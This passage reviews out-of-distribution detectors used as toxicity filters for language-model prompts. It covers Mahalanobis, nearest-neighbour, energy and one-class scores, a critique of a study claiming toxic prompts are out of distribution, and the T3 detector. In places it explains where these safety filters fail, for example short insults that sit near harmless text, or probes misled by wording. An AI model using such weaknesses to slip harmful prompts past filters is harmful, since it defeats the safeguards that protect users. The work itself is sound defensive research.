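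The 6 bits in this example are optimistic, because training on polite text makes polite text more probable but may not make insults much less probable if the model had already learned them well. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the unfamiliar sentences their method missed often began with the same two tokens as familiar ones. A short insult that opens with "Can you" or "I want" would be harder to detect for the same reason.

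### Mahalanobis distance, plain and relative

Distance-based detectors score a prompt by how far its embedding lies from those of a reference set, not by how probable its words are. The simplest measure is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance to the reference set's average embedding. This treats every direction alike, although safe prompts may vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing the distance in each direction by the reference set's spread in that direction.

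Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it as a score for image classifiers. Their method computes the mean embedding μ_c of each class c in the training data and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the embedding's coordinates vary together around those means. The score of a new input with embedding z is its squared distance to the nearest class:

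s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

A reference set of safe prompts often has no classes, in which case the formula needs only one mean μ. The score then equals the negative log-probability of the prompt's embedding under a single Gaussian fitted to the safe embeddings, up to an additive constant and a factor of two.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, with a mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. Point A, at (3, 0), is 3 units from the mean, and point B, at (0, 2), is 2 units away, so A is more unusual by Euclidean distance. But A is only 3 / 2 = 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, while B is 2 / 0.5 = 4, so B is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance. If the first coordinate tracked a prompt's topic and the second its hostility, the Mahalanobis ranking would be the right one for a toxicity filter, but real coordinates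 may not separate topic from hostility this cleanly.

The *relative* Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, to a Gaussian fitted to broad background text. Ren and colleagues adapted it to text generation in 2022, using a sample of the web corpus C4 as the background for summarisation:

s(x) = MD(z) − MD₀(z),

where MD is the squared distance to the reference Gaussian and MD₀ the squared distance to the background one. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to embeddings. Suppose the background in the two-dimensional example has the same mean but a variance of 4 in both directions:

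| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Squared (MD) | Squared, to background (MD₀) | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| B (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 15 |

Point A no longer looks unusual at all, because general text varies just as much in that direction. With BBC articles as the reference set, the relative score on the input articles raised the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.65 to 0.83. But when a model trained to translate general text was given legal documents as unfamiliar input, the relative score lowered the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.39. Ren and colleagues suggest that every method may have done badly on the legal texts because they shared many words with the training data.

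Both versions assume that the reference embeddings form a single rounded cluster. *RainProof* (2022) shows that the embeddings of a translation model form several separate clusters. If a reference set is half recipes and half programming questions, the mean may lie in an empty region between them, and a prompt that resembles neither could get the lowest score.

If the reference set consists of long instructions, a short toxic prompt's distance from it reflects length and format as well as tone, so a short compliment also gets a high score. Including short, informal text in the reference set reduces this problem because the set then varies more in length and format, but a hostile prompt must still differ from safe text in some direction where safe text varies little.

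### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

A detector can also dispense with the Gaussian and compare a prompt directly with individual reference texts. In the method of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, the first step is to scale every embedding to length 1. The detector then measures the distance from the new embedding z to every reference embedding, sorts the distances, and uses the k-th smallest as the score:

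s(x) = ‖ z − z₍ₖ₎ ‖.

Reference texts can now form any number of clusters of any shape. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 is essential because their length would otherwise affect every distance. Familiar images tended to have longer embeddings, so without scaling they could lie far from one another. Scaling cut the false positive rate by 61 percentage points in one of the paper's experiments. The squared distance between two scaled embeddings equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on direction.

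On the same image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 38% of unfamiliar images and the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 29%. The nearest-neighbour detector's advantage does not seem to carry over to text, because the two scores performed similarly in the comparison by Chen and colleagues described below.

Sun and colleagues also prove that, given their density estimate, the method matches the best possible decision rule if unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense region of familiar ones. Toxic prompts probably violate that condition. "You're an absolute star" and "You're an absolute moron" differ by one word, so an embedding model may place them close together. An insult with many such harmless neighbours gets a low OOD score.

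A larger k reduces the influence of harmful texts that were included in the reference set by mistake, but it also reduces the influence of small groups of legitimate texts. If the reference set contains 20 insults and k is 10, a similar insult can have ten close neighbours and pass as in-distribution. With k at 50 it cannot, unless safe texts are also close to it. But at that setting, adding 20 harmless Swahili prompts to correct false alarms would not help, because a new Swahili prompt would still lack 50 close neighbours.

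### The energy score

The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), needs a classifier that sorts inputs into C known classes. For each class, the classifier computes a number called a logit, f_c(x), which is higher the better the input fits the class. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) writes the energy as

E(x) = −T · log Σ_c exp( f_c(x) / T ),

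where T is a temperature, often set to 1, and not the number of tokens. High energy means that no class fits well. With T = 1, logits of 6 and 1 give an energy of −6.0, and logits of 0.5 and 0.2 give −1.1, so the second input looks more unusual.

Whether a prompt counts as unusual depends entirely on the classes, and toxicity filters have no good set of classes to use. If the classes are "safe" and "toxic", an obvious insult might get logits of 1 and 6. Its energy is −6.0, the same as for an obviously safe prompt with logits of 6 and 1, because the formula does not distinguish between the classes. The score would single out prompts that are hard to classify, which are not necessarily toxic.

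If the classes are kinds of request, such as "baggage" and "refunds", then "Your airline is run by idiots, where is my bag?" fits "baggage" very well and gets a low energy. If all the reference texts belong to the single class "safe", a classifier has nothing to learn. When Ganguly and colleagues adapted classifier-based detectors from image research to safe text, they therefore had to train an auxiliary classifier to separate safe texts from synthetic background data. Its logits depend on how that background data was made.

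Even with meaningful classes, how well energy works depends on the type of shift. Ouyang and colleagues trained a classifier on 150 kinds of request to a voice assistant, and energy detected requests of unknown kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. When they trained a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative, energy detected reviews of businesses with an AUROC of 0.77. A restaurant review that says "delicious" is clearly positive, so the classifier easily assigns it to a class.

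### One-class models

A one-class model draws a boundary around the safe examples and treats everything outside as suspect. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) compares a new embedding z with a selection of reference embeddings zᵢ:

s(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ · exp( −γ · ‖ z − zᵢ ‖² ).

Each term in the sum is close to its weight αᵢ when z is near zᵢ and falls towards zero as z moves away. Training sets the weights and the cut-off ρ. A positive score means the prompt lies outside the boundary. The user chooses γ, which determines how quickly similarity fades with distance, and ν, which caps the share of reference examples that training may leave outside the boundary. Ganguly and colleagues tried values of ν from 0.01 to 0.5.

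A Gaussian mixture model instead describes the safe examples as several bell-shaped clusters with weights πⱼ, means μⱼ and covariances Σⱼ:

s(x) = −log Σⱼ πⱼ · N(z; μⱼ, Σⱼ),

where N is the Gaussian density. With one cluster, it ranks prompts exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does, and with more it can represent recipes and programming questions separately. Ganguly and colleagues allowed between 1 and 64 clusters and selected the number with a criterion that penalises complexity. They fitted both models to twelve numbers that describe a prompt's relation to its neighbours in three embedding spaces, and not to the embeddings themselves.

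That extra step may matter a lot. When Sun and colleagues fitted a one-class SVM directly to image embeddings, its AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.98 for the nearest-neighbour distance on the same embeddings. They tested only images, and the SVM's settings can strongly affect the result.

Toxic text is hard to detect this way because the boundary has to enclose many kinds of harmless text. If the reference set covers complaints, jokes, song lyrics and angry but legitimate questions, the region must be large, and many insults will fall inside it. A narrower reference set shrinks the region but leaves more harmless prompts outside.

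### The model, the layer, the pooling and the number of examples

All the detectors that use embeddings share some choices that the formulas leave open, and these can matter as much as the formula.

A detector cannot separate two prompts if the model represents them the same way. Feng and colleagues point out that a model's activations can lose distinctions that were irrelevant in its training. In their largest Qwen guard model, activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. The Mahalanobis distance helped more with failures far from that line than with failures close to it.

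A bigger model sometimes helped too. For Qwen guards with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, adding the distance increased the share of failures caught by 4.8, 6.4 and 7.6 percentage points, respectively. For the Gemma models, the gain rose from 3.4 points at 2 billion parameters to 6.0 at 9 billion, then fell to 2.6 at 27 billion. The authors suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model poorly because they used the same settings for all sizes.

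The score is usually computed from the last layer before the output, but Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of an image classifier often separated unfamiliar images better. They combined the scores from all the layers in a weighted sum. Learning the weights normally requires validation examples of what the detector should flag. A detector based only on safe text has no such examples, but they report that tuning on the training data alone also worked. It is unclear how far these findings apply to toxic text, because the layers of an image classifier progress from edges and textures to objects, and language models have no exact equivalent.

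**Pooling.** A model produces activations for every token, but the detector needs one vector per prompt. In their 2022 paper, Ren and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens. Averaging can cause the same dilution as in the slur example, though less severely, because the activations at later tokens also reflect the words before them. Taking the highest value of each coordinate across tokens preserves extremes. A third option is to use only the last token's activations, which can draw on the entire prompt.

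Feng and colleagues compared the three using the Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They combined each version of the Mahalanobis distance with the same guard model, which alone caught 38.8% of unfamiliar failures on average:

| Activations from | Mean over tokens | Maximum over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuned guard model | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

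Only one combination made a large difference. The guard bases its verdict on the last token, so training concentrates information about safety there. In a pretrained model, the last token's activations are mainly used to predict the next word. Prompts in RealToxicityPrompts stop mid-sentence, so these activations may reflect the unfinished grammar more than an earlier insult.

**The size of the reference set.** A covariance matrix for embeddings with 1,024 dimensions contains 524,800 distinct numbers. The formula requires inverting this matrix, which is impossible with fewer examples than dimensions unless the user adds a correction. In their 2022 paper, Ren and colleagues used 10,000 examples for summarisation and 100,000 for translation. Nearest-neighbour methods can work with fewer examples. Sun and colleagues kept only 1% of their largest image collection, about ten images per class,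 reduced k from 1,000 to 10 to match, and got nearly the same results.

Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector's performance levels off at 500 to 1,000 safe examples. Fitting a model to twelve numbers takes far less data than fitting one to a thousand. But these figures only show how many examples the detector needs for stable results on test prompts from the same sources as the reference set. A set of 1,000 prompts may not cover the range of harmless things that people write, and a detector will flag harmless prompts of any kind the set lacks.

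### Whether to fine-tune the model

In 2023, two groups found that fine-tuning a model on the reference set can make OOD detection worse, even though it teaches the model which texts should count as normal. According to a summary by Ganguly and colleagues, one of the groups, Uppaal and colleagues, found that pretrained models already group texts into clean clusters by domain. Fine-tuning for a task breaks up these clusters, and unfamiliar texts can then fall in the gaps and go undetected.

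The other group's results show when this happens. Chen and colleagues took RoBERTa, a language model with 110 million parameters, and compared its embeddings before and after fine-tuning it to classify the reference texts. They used four tests dominated by background shift, such as long film reviews against short ones, and four dominated by semantic shift, such as news on topics missing from the reference set. The AUROCs were:

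| Detector | Model | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Pretrained | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbour | Pretrained | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Energy | Fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Fine-tuning improved detection of text with new meanings but worsened detection of text with new styles or sources. Repeated tests of the embeddings during fine-tuning on short film reviews help explain the decline. A sentence's length and word order became steadily harder to recover from the embeddings, and detection of the long reviews worsened at the same time. The classifier did not need length to tell praise from criticism, so training discarded that information. Techniques that preserve more of the original model reduced the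 damage but fell far short of undoing it.

They solved this by using both models. The detector computes a Mahalanobis distance in each model, then subtracts the mean distance for held-out reference texts and divides by the standard deviation. This puts the two distances on the same scale, and the detector averages them. On average, this did better than any single method they tested, though not in every setting.

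Since then, Ganguly and colleagues have cited the damage from fine-tuning and used three ready-made embedding models without further training. Feng and colleagues got their best results from a fine-tuned guard, as the pooling comparison shows. The two findings are compatible, because the guard had been trained on conversations labelled safe and unsafe, so its activations already reflected that distinction before anyone fitted a Gaussian to the safe ones. A detector built on such a guard uses examples of harm indirectly, even if its own reference set contains none.

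A pretrained model should detect toxic prompts well if they differ from the reference prompts in source, length or format, which is background shift, and worst if they differ only in hostility, which is semantic shift. Fine-tuning helped with semantic shift when the reference texts had informative labels, such as news topics or kinds of request. A set of prompts labelled only "safe" would need a second label. The natural choice is "toxic", which would turn the detector into a guard model.

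## Testing high-bias prompts against ordinary ones

Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether prompts that draw biased text are out of distribution. To reduce bias in stories written by language models, they update a small part of the model whenever a passage scores as too biased. To justify changing a model during use, they tried to show that high-bias prompts are out of distribution and that models that aren't updated do worse on them. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, they present both points as demonstrated.

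### The detection result

The reference set was WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas that Reddit users posted for others to write up. The detectors had to distinguish these from the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts. Two distance scores used embeddings from Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and Shen and colleagues added a likelihood ratio as a baseline.

| Detector | AUROC | 95% confidence interval | AUPR |
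|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (k = 10) | 0.9922 | 0.9888 to 0.9951 | 0.9962 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9881 | 0.9839 to 0.9917 | 0.9946 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.7074 | 0.6891 to 0.7260 | 0.8667 |

AUPR is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged prompts that were flagged correctly) against recall. It depends on how many prompts come from each dataset, which Shen and colleagues do not report, so AUROC is easier to interpret.

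The confidence intervals show how much the AUROC might change with a different sample from the same two datasets. The intervals for the two distance scores overlap, so the small gap between them may be due to chance. The interval for the likelihood ratio is far below both, and chance cannot explain that gap. The intervals don't account for the choice of datasets, and a different collection of ordinary prompts could move the AUROC by much more than half a point.

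It is also unclear which prompts the detectors scored. For their experiments on model output, Shen and colleagues scanned up to 50,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, kept those with a bias score of at least 0.4, and sampled 300. They do not say whether the detection test used the same 300, and the intervals suggest that it did not. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.71 based on only 300 toxic prompts would have an interval about 5 to 7 points wide, no matter how many story ideas they were compared with, but the published interval is 3.7 points wide. If the detectors scored a larger, unfiltered sample, most of the prompts in it were non-toxic, since 78% of the dataset is.

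The scoring also suggests that "high-bias" mostly means toxic here. The score that triggers updates is the average of three toxicity classifiers, and the prompt filter appears to use the same scale. In Shen and colleagues' examples, "Asian students are good at math", a clear stereotype, scores 0.33, so a cut-off of 0.4 would exclude it. "Black holes are fascinating objects in astrophysics" scores 0.19, mostly because one of the three classifiers gives it 0.53.

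Shen and colleagues call a dataset far OOD when a detector's AUROC exceeds 0.95, so RealToxicityPrompts is far from the story ideas under the two distance scores but near them under the likelihood ratio. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe near and far in terms of how similar the inputs are. By that standard, half-sentences from news sites and blogs are far from story ideas, whichever detector one uses.

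### Why the likelihood ratio disagreed

Distance and likelihood scores can disagree this much even when both are computed correctly. Chen and colleagues found a larger gap between two datasets that researchers use to train toxicity classifiers. With tweets as the reference set and Wikipedia comments as the new texts, the nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.93 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.91. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.35, worse than guessing. When they swapped the datasets, perplexity's AUROC rose to 0.84. Tweets were apparently harder to predict than Wikipedia comments even for a model trained on tweets, so perplexity ranked the unfamiliar comments as more normal. The distance scores separated the two datasets regardless of how predictable the comments were.

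A likelihood ratio should cancel out some of that general difficulty, but the result depends on which two models it compares, and Shen and colleagues do not describe theirs. If one model was trained on story ideas and the other on general text, the ratio should have separated the datasets fairly well, as a similar ratio did for film and business reviews in tests by Ouyang and colleagues. If neither model was trained on WritingPrompts, the ratio did not measure distance from WritingPrompts, and we can't tell from the 0.71 result whether the toxic prompts are near or far.

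Short prompts may have contributed too. Suppose the general model gives each token of web prose a log-probability 0.2 bits higher on average than the story model does, the story model has the same advantage on story ideas, and these differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 bits from token to token. If every text has 12 tokens, about the average for RealToxicityPrompts, the total differences average 2.4 bits in opposite directions with a standard deviation of 5.2 bits, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. With 100 tokens per text, the same two models would give an AUROC of 0.97.

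A likelihood ratio is supposed to remove the background, but without knowing the two models, there is no good reason to believe that it did so here. The gap between 0.99 and 0.71 therefore can't be taken as a measure of how much the distance scores depend on style.

### Does unfamiliarity make the output worse?

Shen and colleagues also compared what models write after safe and toxic prompts. In their standard setup, a model continues each prompt with a story in four segments of 128 tokens. Three classifiers then score the text, two for stereotypes and one for sensitive content. The bias score is the average of their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

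| Model | Safe prompts | Toxic prompts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.289 | 0.452 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B with self-correction | 0.395 | 0.437 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.395 | 0.454 | 0.059 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, debiased | 0.389 | 0.471 | 0.082 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.449 | 0.525 | 0.076 |

Every model's score rises, and the rise for Qwen3-4B is too large to be noise. It is hard to attribute that rise to a distribution shift, because the largest rise is in a model that nobody had debiased, and Shen and colleagues argue that debiased models fail on unfamiliar prompts.

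The two DeepSeek models allow a fairer check. Debiasing lowered the score by 0.006 on safe prompts and raised it by 0.017 on toxic ones. The scores on toxic prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so with 300 prompts per model, a difference of 0.017 is about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. By this measure, debiasing did almost nothing even on safe prompts, so there was hardly any benefit to lose on unfamiliar ones.

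A small rise does not necessarily mean that a model is robust. The self-correcting version of Qwen, which reviews its own output, has the smallest rise in the table. Its rise is smaller than the original Qwen's mostly because it did worse on safe prompts. Its score is 0.106 worse than the original's on those prompts and only 0.015 better on toxic ones.

A simpler explanation for the rise is that language models continue text in the same tone, and an insult usually comes in the middle of an angry passage. One of the toxic prompts in the paper ends mid-sentence: "Unfortunately, the alpha-nerd has inherited all of his ancestral bully's bad habits: belittling". Any sensible continuation has to say whom he belittles, and probably lists more bad habits. Qwen3-4B did that, and its first segment scored 0.71 for bias. By the fourth segment, it was writing about creativity as a way of coping, and the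 score was 0.24.

The averages are consistent with this one example. With the update method on, mean bias was 0.468 for stories of two segments, 0.443 for four and 0.420 for eight. Shen and colleagues attribute the decline to the extra opportunities for correction in longer stories. The same pattern would appear if stories became milder without correction as they moved away from a toxic opening.

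Older results from Gehman and colleagues are better evidence because the toxic and non-toxic prompts came from the same source and had the same format. For GPT-2, the most toxic of 25 continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.51 after non-toxic ones. Toxic prompts made the output more toxic even though they came from nearly the same source as GPT-2's training text.

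GPT-1 was trained on books instead of web pages, so the prompts should have been further from its training data than from GPT-2's, but its gap was no larger. Its averages were 0.78 and 0.58, a gap of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for GPT-2. GPT-1 was more toxic overall, which Gehman and colleagues link to toxic content in the books, and this complicates the comparison. Still, the results give no evidence that unfamiliar web text widens the gap.

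They also trained GPT-2 further on either non-toxic or toxic documents. The average for toxic prompts, originally 0.75, fell to 0.57 after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 0.85 after training on toxic ones. This is evidence against the idea that models write toxic text because toxic prompts are unlike their training data, since training on more toxic text should then have made the output less toxic.

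Shen and colleagues may mean that the prompts are unfamiliar to the debiasing procedure, not to the model's original training. That would be a reasonable claim, and harmful behaviour that a safety method never covered is a real problem. But their comparison does not test that claim, because they do not report which prompts the debiased models had seen. They also do not describe the safe prompts in this comparison. If those were story ideas, the safe and toxic prompts differed in genre as well as toxicity.

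The human annotators rated only continuations of low-toxicity prompts, so their ratings can't confirm the difference between safe and toxic prompts. Only classifiers measured that difference, and they may score a story as biased for depicting a bully even if the story condemns him.

### Genre, length, format and source

The main objection to the detection result is that toxicity is only one of many differences between the two datasets. WritingPrompts contains premises for fiction, usually complete ones, while RealToxicityPrompts contains short, unfinished sentences from web pages. Many prompts in the public release of WritingPrompts also begin with a tag in square brackets, usually "WP". Shen and colleagues do not say whether they removed the tag, and a detector could do very well using it alone.

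The paper lists among its contributions the finding that the high-bias set is consistently more out of distribution than the low-bias set. But its detection test does not compare high and low bias within a single dataset, and it reports no bias scores for the story ideas. Elsewhere, the paper describes the result more accurately, saying that RealToxicityPrompts is "strongly OOD relative to the WritingPrompts style".

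Shen and colleagues assume that WritingPrompts represents normal prompts. They define in-distribution prompts as those seen while developing a debiasing method, but they do not show that any tested model was developed on WritingPrompts. Their own method takes safe text from Wikipedia and from template sentences about social groups. They acknowledge part of this problem in their limitations, noting that the evaluation covers one pair of datasets and only English.

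Near-perfect scores are common when detectors compare datasets from different sources. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used embeddings from RoBERTa without further training. Both distance scores had an AUROC of 1.000 on several other datasets when the reference set was posts from internet newsgroups. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Chen and colleagues, who also used RoBERTa, and of Shen and colleagues.

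| Reference set | New texts | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Source of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews | 1.000 | 1.000 | Uppaal and colleagues |
| Newsgroup posts | Requests to an assistant | 1.000 | 1.000 | Uppaal and colleagues |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 0.967 | 0.996 | Uppaal and colleagues |
| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 0.928 | 0.906 | Chen and colleagues |
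| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 0.795 | 0.838 | Chen and colleagues |
| Some news categories | Other categories, same news source | 0.816 | 0.550 | Uppaal and colleagues |
| Story ideas | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.992 | 0.988 | Shen and colleagues |

The two collections of film reviews are probably the closest parallel, since they differ mainly in length and in how professional the writing is. Their AUROCs are about as high as those for story ideas against RealToxicityPrompts, though nobody chose the short reviews for being toxic. The tweets and the Wikipedia comments each include both toxic and safe texts, yet a detector can separate the two collections fairly well by source and style.

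These results come from a smaller and older model, so they do not prove that Qwen3-4B would separate non-toxic web openings from story ideas just as easily, but they make it likely. One would expect an AUROC of 0.99 from two collections this different, even if neither contained any insults.

Detectors may do worse when the reference and new texts share a source and style. Uppaal and colleagues split one news dataset, using some categories as the reference set and others as new texts. Detection performance dropped to 0.816 with the nearest-neighbour score and to 0.550 with the Mahalanobis distance, the latter barely better than guessing. Toxic and non-toxic sentences from one website would be a similar case, although insults may stand out more or less than an unfamiliar news topic does.

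### What the detectors respond to

We cannot tell from a prompt's distance to a reference set which difference between them caused that distance. Li and colleagues (not the group behind the 4chan experiments) make a broader version of this argument about image classifiers. A detector based on embeddings measures whether an input is far from the training examples in the model's representation. They argue that this is a different question from whether the input came from another distribution, and that adjusting the detector's formula will not solve the problem.

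They identify two failures. In the first, the embeddings do not contain the relevant difference. They trained a classifier to sort pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the model to distinguish cats from dogs, so it represented them similarly, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs.

In the second failure, the embeddings contain the relevant difference, but the distance also includes many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues found the directions in the embeddings that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Using only those directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

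The second failure matters more for toxic prompts. Qwen3-4B was trained on a huge range of text, so its embeddings almost certainly reflect hostility in some way, but they also reflect genre, length and whether a sentence is finished. A detector trained only on story ideas adds up all the differences between a prompt and those ideas, because nothing in its training data indicates that hostility matters to its user and unfinished sentences don't.

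In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, the detectors correctly identified text from another distribution. This does not show that they identified toxicity, or that they could pick out a toxic story idea among harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates harmful content from its usual form. They trained probes on a language model's activations to tell malicious instructions from ordinary ones. The probes were about 99% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious instruction with something harmless while keeping the instruction's length and grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

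The probes' accuracy on the new versions fell to between 8% and 37%, depending on the model and dataset. They flagged most of these harmless instructions because the wording resembled that of malicious ones, whereas a probe that recognised harm should have classified them as harmless.

As a further check, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the original phrasing, and accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The content was harmless both times, so the change in wording caused the recovery. Individual words also affected the probes, which gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

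Wang and colleagues compared the probes with word-counting classifiers, which were 84% to 100% accurate and usually above 95%. When such a simple method does that well, a high score on the same data is weak evidence that a more complicated method detects harm rather than particular words.

This finding may not fully apply to toxic prompts, for two reasons. The probes learned from labelled malicious examples, while an OOD detector learns only from its reference set. Malicious instructions can also be polite, so wording is a poorer guide to them than to insults. Neither difference removes the doubt about the detection result, though. An OOD detector has even less information than the probes about which features matter, because its reference set contains no harmful text.

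The probes may have classified the paraphrases as harmless partly because GPT-4o's style resembled that of Alpaca, one of the sets of ordinary instructions that Wang and colleagues used in training. A language model wrote most of Alpaca. Any test that uses rewritten prompts has to account for the rewriter's style.

### A test that would isolate toxicity

RealToxicityPrompts contains most of the material for a better test, because its toxic and non-toxic openings come from the same corpus and procedure. The simplest addition to the published comparison would be to replace the toxic openings with non-toxic ones and recompute the AUROC against WritingPrompts. If the AUROC stayed near 0.99, differences in source and format would be enough to produce the published result.

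That would still not show whether toxicity itself raises the score. When almost every web opening scores higher than almost every story idea, the AUROC is already close to 1 and can barely rise further, even if toxicity has an additional effect. The test therefore also needs to compare toxic openings directly with non-toxic ones.

The two groups should match in length, and ideally in topic. For example, an insult aimed at a politician would be paired with a neutral statement about a politician, with the same number of tokens. Without matching on topic, a detector might separate the groups because toxic sentences are more often about sex or politics. But some text is toxic largely because of its subject, so matching on topic would give a useful but narrower result that applies only to tone within a topic.

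The non-toxic openings also need some screening, because many come from sentences that end in something toxic. The test should use only those whose second half is non-toxic too. It would also help to leave out borderline scores and have people check a sample of the 2020 labels.

Comparing each toxic prompt with a milder rewrite would give even tighter control. For example, "The mayor is a lying idiot, and everyone who voted for him" could become "The mayor is a poor manager, and everyone who voted for him". Both prompts have the same topic, length and grammar, and both stop mid-sentence. If the original scores higher than the rewrite in most pairs, the toxic wording probably raises the score.

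But rewriting may itself change the score, as the experiment with GPT-4o suggests. The same rewriter should therefore produce a second version that stays toxic, such as "The mayor is a crooked moron, and everyone who voted for him". If this version scores as low as the polite one, the rewriter's style explains the drop. The test also needs about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 55 to 45.

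Each comparison has a different reading:

| Comparison | Reference set | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC well above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic web openings against new story ideas | Story ideas | Source and format do not explain the published result | Source and format separate the datasets without toxicity |
| Toxic against matched non-toxic web openings | Story ideas | Toxicity adds no distance from story ideas | Toxic openings are further from story ideas than harmless ones |
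| Toxic against matched non-toxic web openings | Other non-toxic web openings | Toxic openings are not unusual for their source | Toxic openings are unusual even for their source |
| Toxic openings against polite rewrites | Other non-toxic web openings | Toxic wording does not affect the score | Toxic wording raises the score, if toxic rewrites also score high |

For the rewritten pairs, the share of pairs in which the toxic version scores higher takes the place of the AUROC.

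The AUROC could also be clearly below 0.5. Stories often contain threats, violence and angry dialogue, so a toxic prompt could resemble a story idea more than a neutral sentence about tax policy does. Such a result would count directly against the claim that toxic prompts are further from ordinary ones, at least for this reference set.

If the distance score separates toxic from non-toxic openings poorly, a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings would show why. Li and colleagues trained such a classifier on labelled familiar and unfamiliar examples to estimate how well any detector could do with a given set of embeddings. If a similar classifier separated toxic from non-toxic openings easily, the embeddings would contain the information and the distance score would not be using it. If the classifier also failed, a different model or layer might help, but a different distance formula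 probably would not.

None of the studies described here ran this set of comparisons on toxic prompts. Uppaal and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested detectors on text from different sources without deliberately varying its toxicity. Wang and colleagues removed the harm while keeping the form, but they used trained probes. Their results suggest that the first comparison in the table would give a high AUROC. The comparisons within RealToxicityPrompts are harder to predict. The news results suggest an AUROC between chance and 0.8, with the nearest-neighbour distance scoring higher than the Mahalanobis distance.

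Testing the claim about worse output requires a similar design, with toxic and non-toxic prompts from both sources. Suppose Qwen3-4B's bias score were about 0.45 after toxic prompts and 0.29 after non-toxic ones, whichever source they came from. The model would then be continuing toxic text with more toxic text, and familiarity would not matter. If non-toxic web openings also raised the score to 0.45, the unfamiliar format would be the better explanation.

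A further test could compare only prompts that are equally toxic. If those with higher OOD scores still drew more biased output, unfamiliarity would have some effect apart from toxicity. Another test could compare a debiased model with its original on the same prompts to see whether debiasing helps less as the OOD score rises. The debiasing would first have to work on familiar prompts, and the DeepSeek model's improvement of 0.006 does not show that it does.

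## How detectors compare on toxicity and hate-speech benchmarks

Shen and colleagues compared three scores on one pair of datasets. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly et al., ICLR 2026) makes a much broader comparison. It introduces T3, a detector that learns only from safe prompts, and tests it against other OOD detectors, guard models and commercial moderation services. T3 had an AUROC of 0.97 on RealToxicityPrompts, the highest in the comparison, but between 0.58 and 0.73 on harmful questions that resemble ordinary ones.

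The 0.97 is hard to interpret because the safe prompts came from different sources than the toxic ones, and because T3 computes part of each prompt's score from the other prompts in the test.

### How T3 scores a prompt

Ganguly and colleagues argue that safe prompts, however varied, form a typical set that fills only a small region of embedding space, and that harmful prompts tend to fall outside that region. They support the first claim with the thin shell of safe embeddings described earlier. The shell is not evidence for the second claim, because they measured it only on safe instructions, and a harmful question can lie in it too.

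T3 runs each prompt through three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2), each of which turns the text into a single vector, or embedding. For each encoder, T3 computes four features that *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) had used to detect unusual and AI-generated images.

T3's features depend on balls drawn around the prompts. The ball around each reference prompt is just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, and the ball around each test prompt is just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts.

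- *Precision* is 1 if the test prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- *Density* is the number of reference balls that contain the test prompt, divided by k times the size of the reference set.
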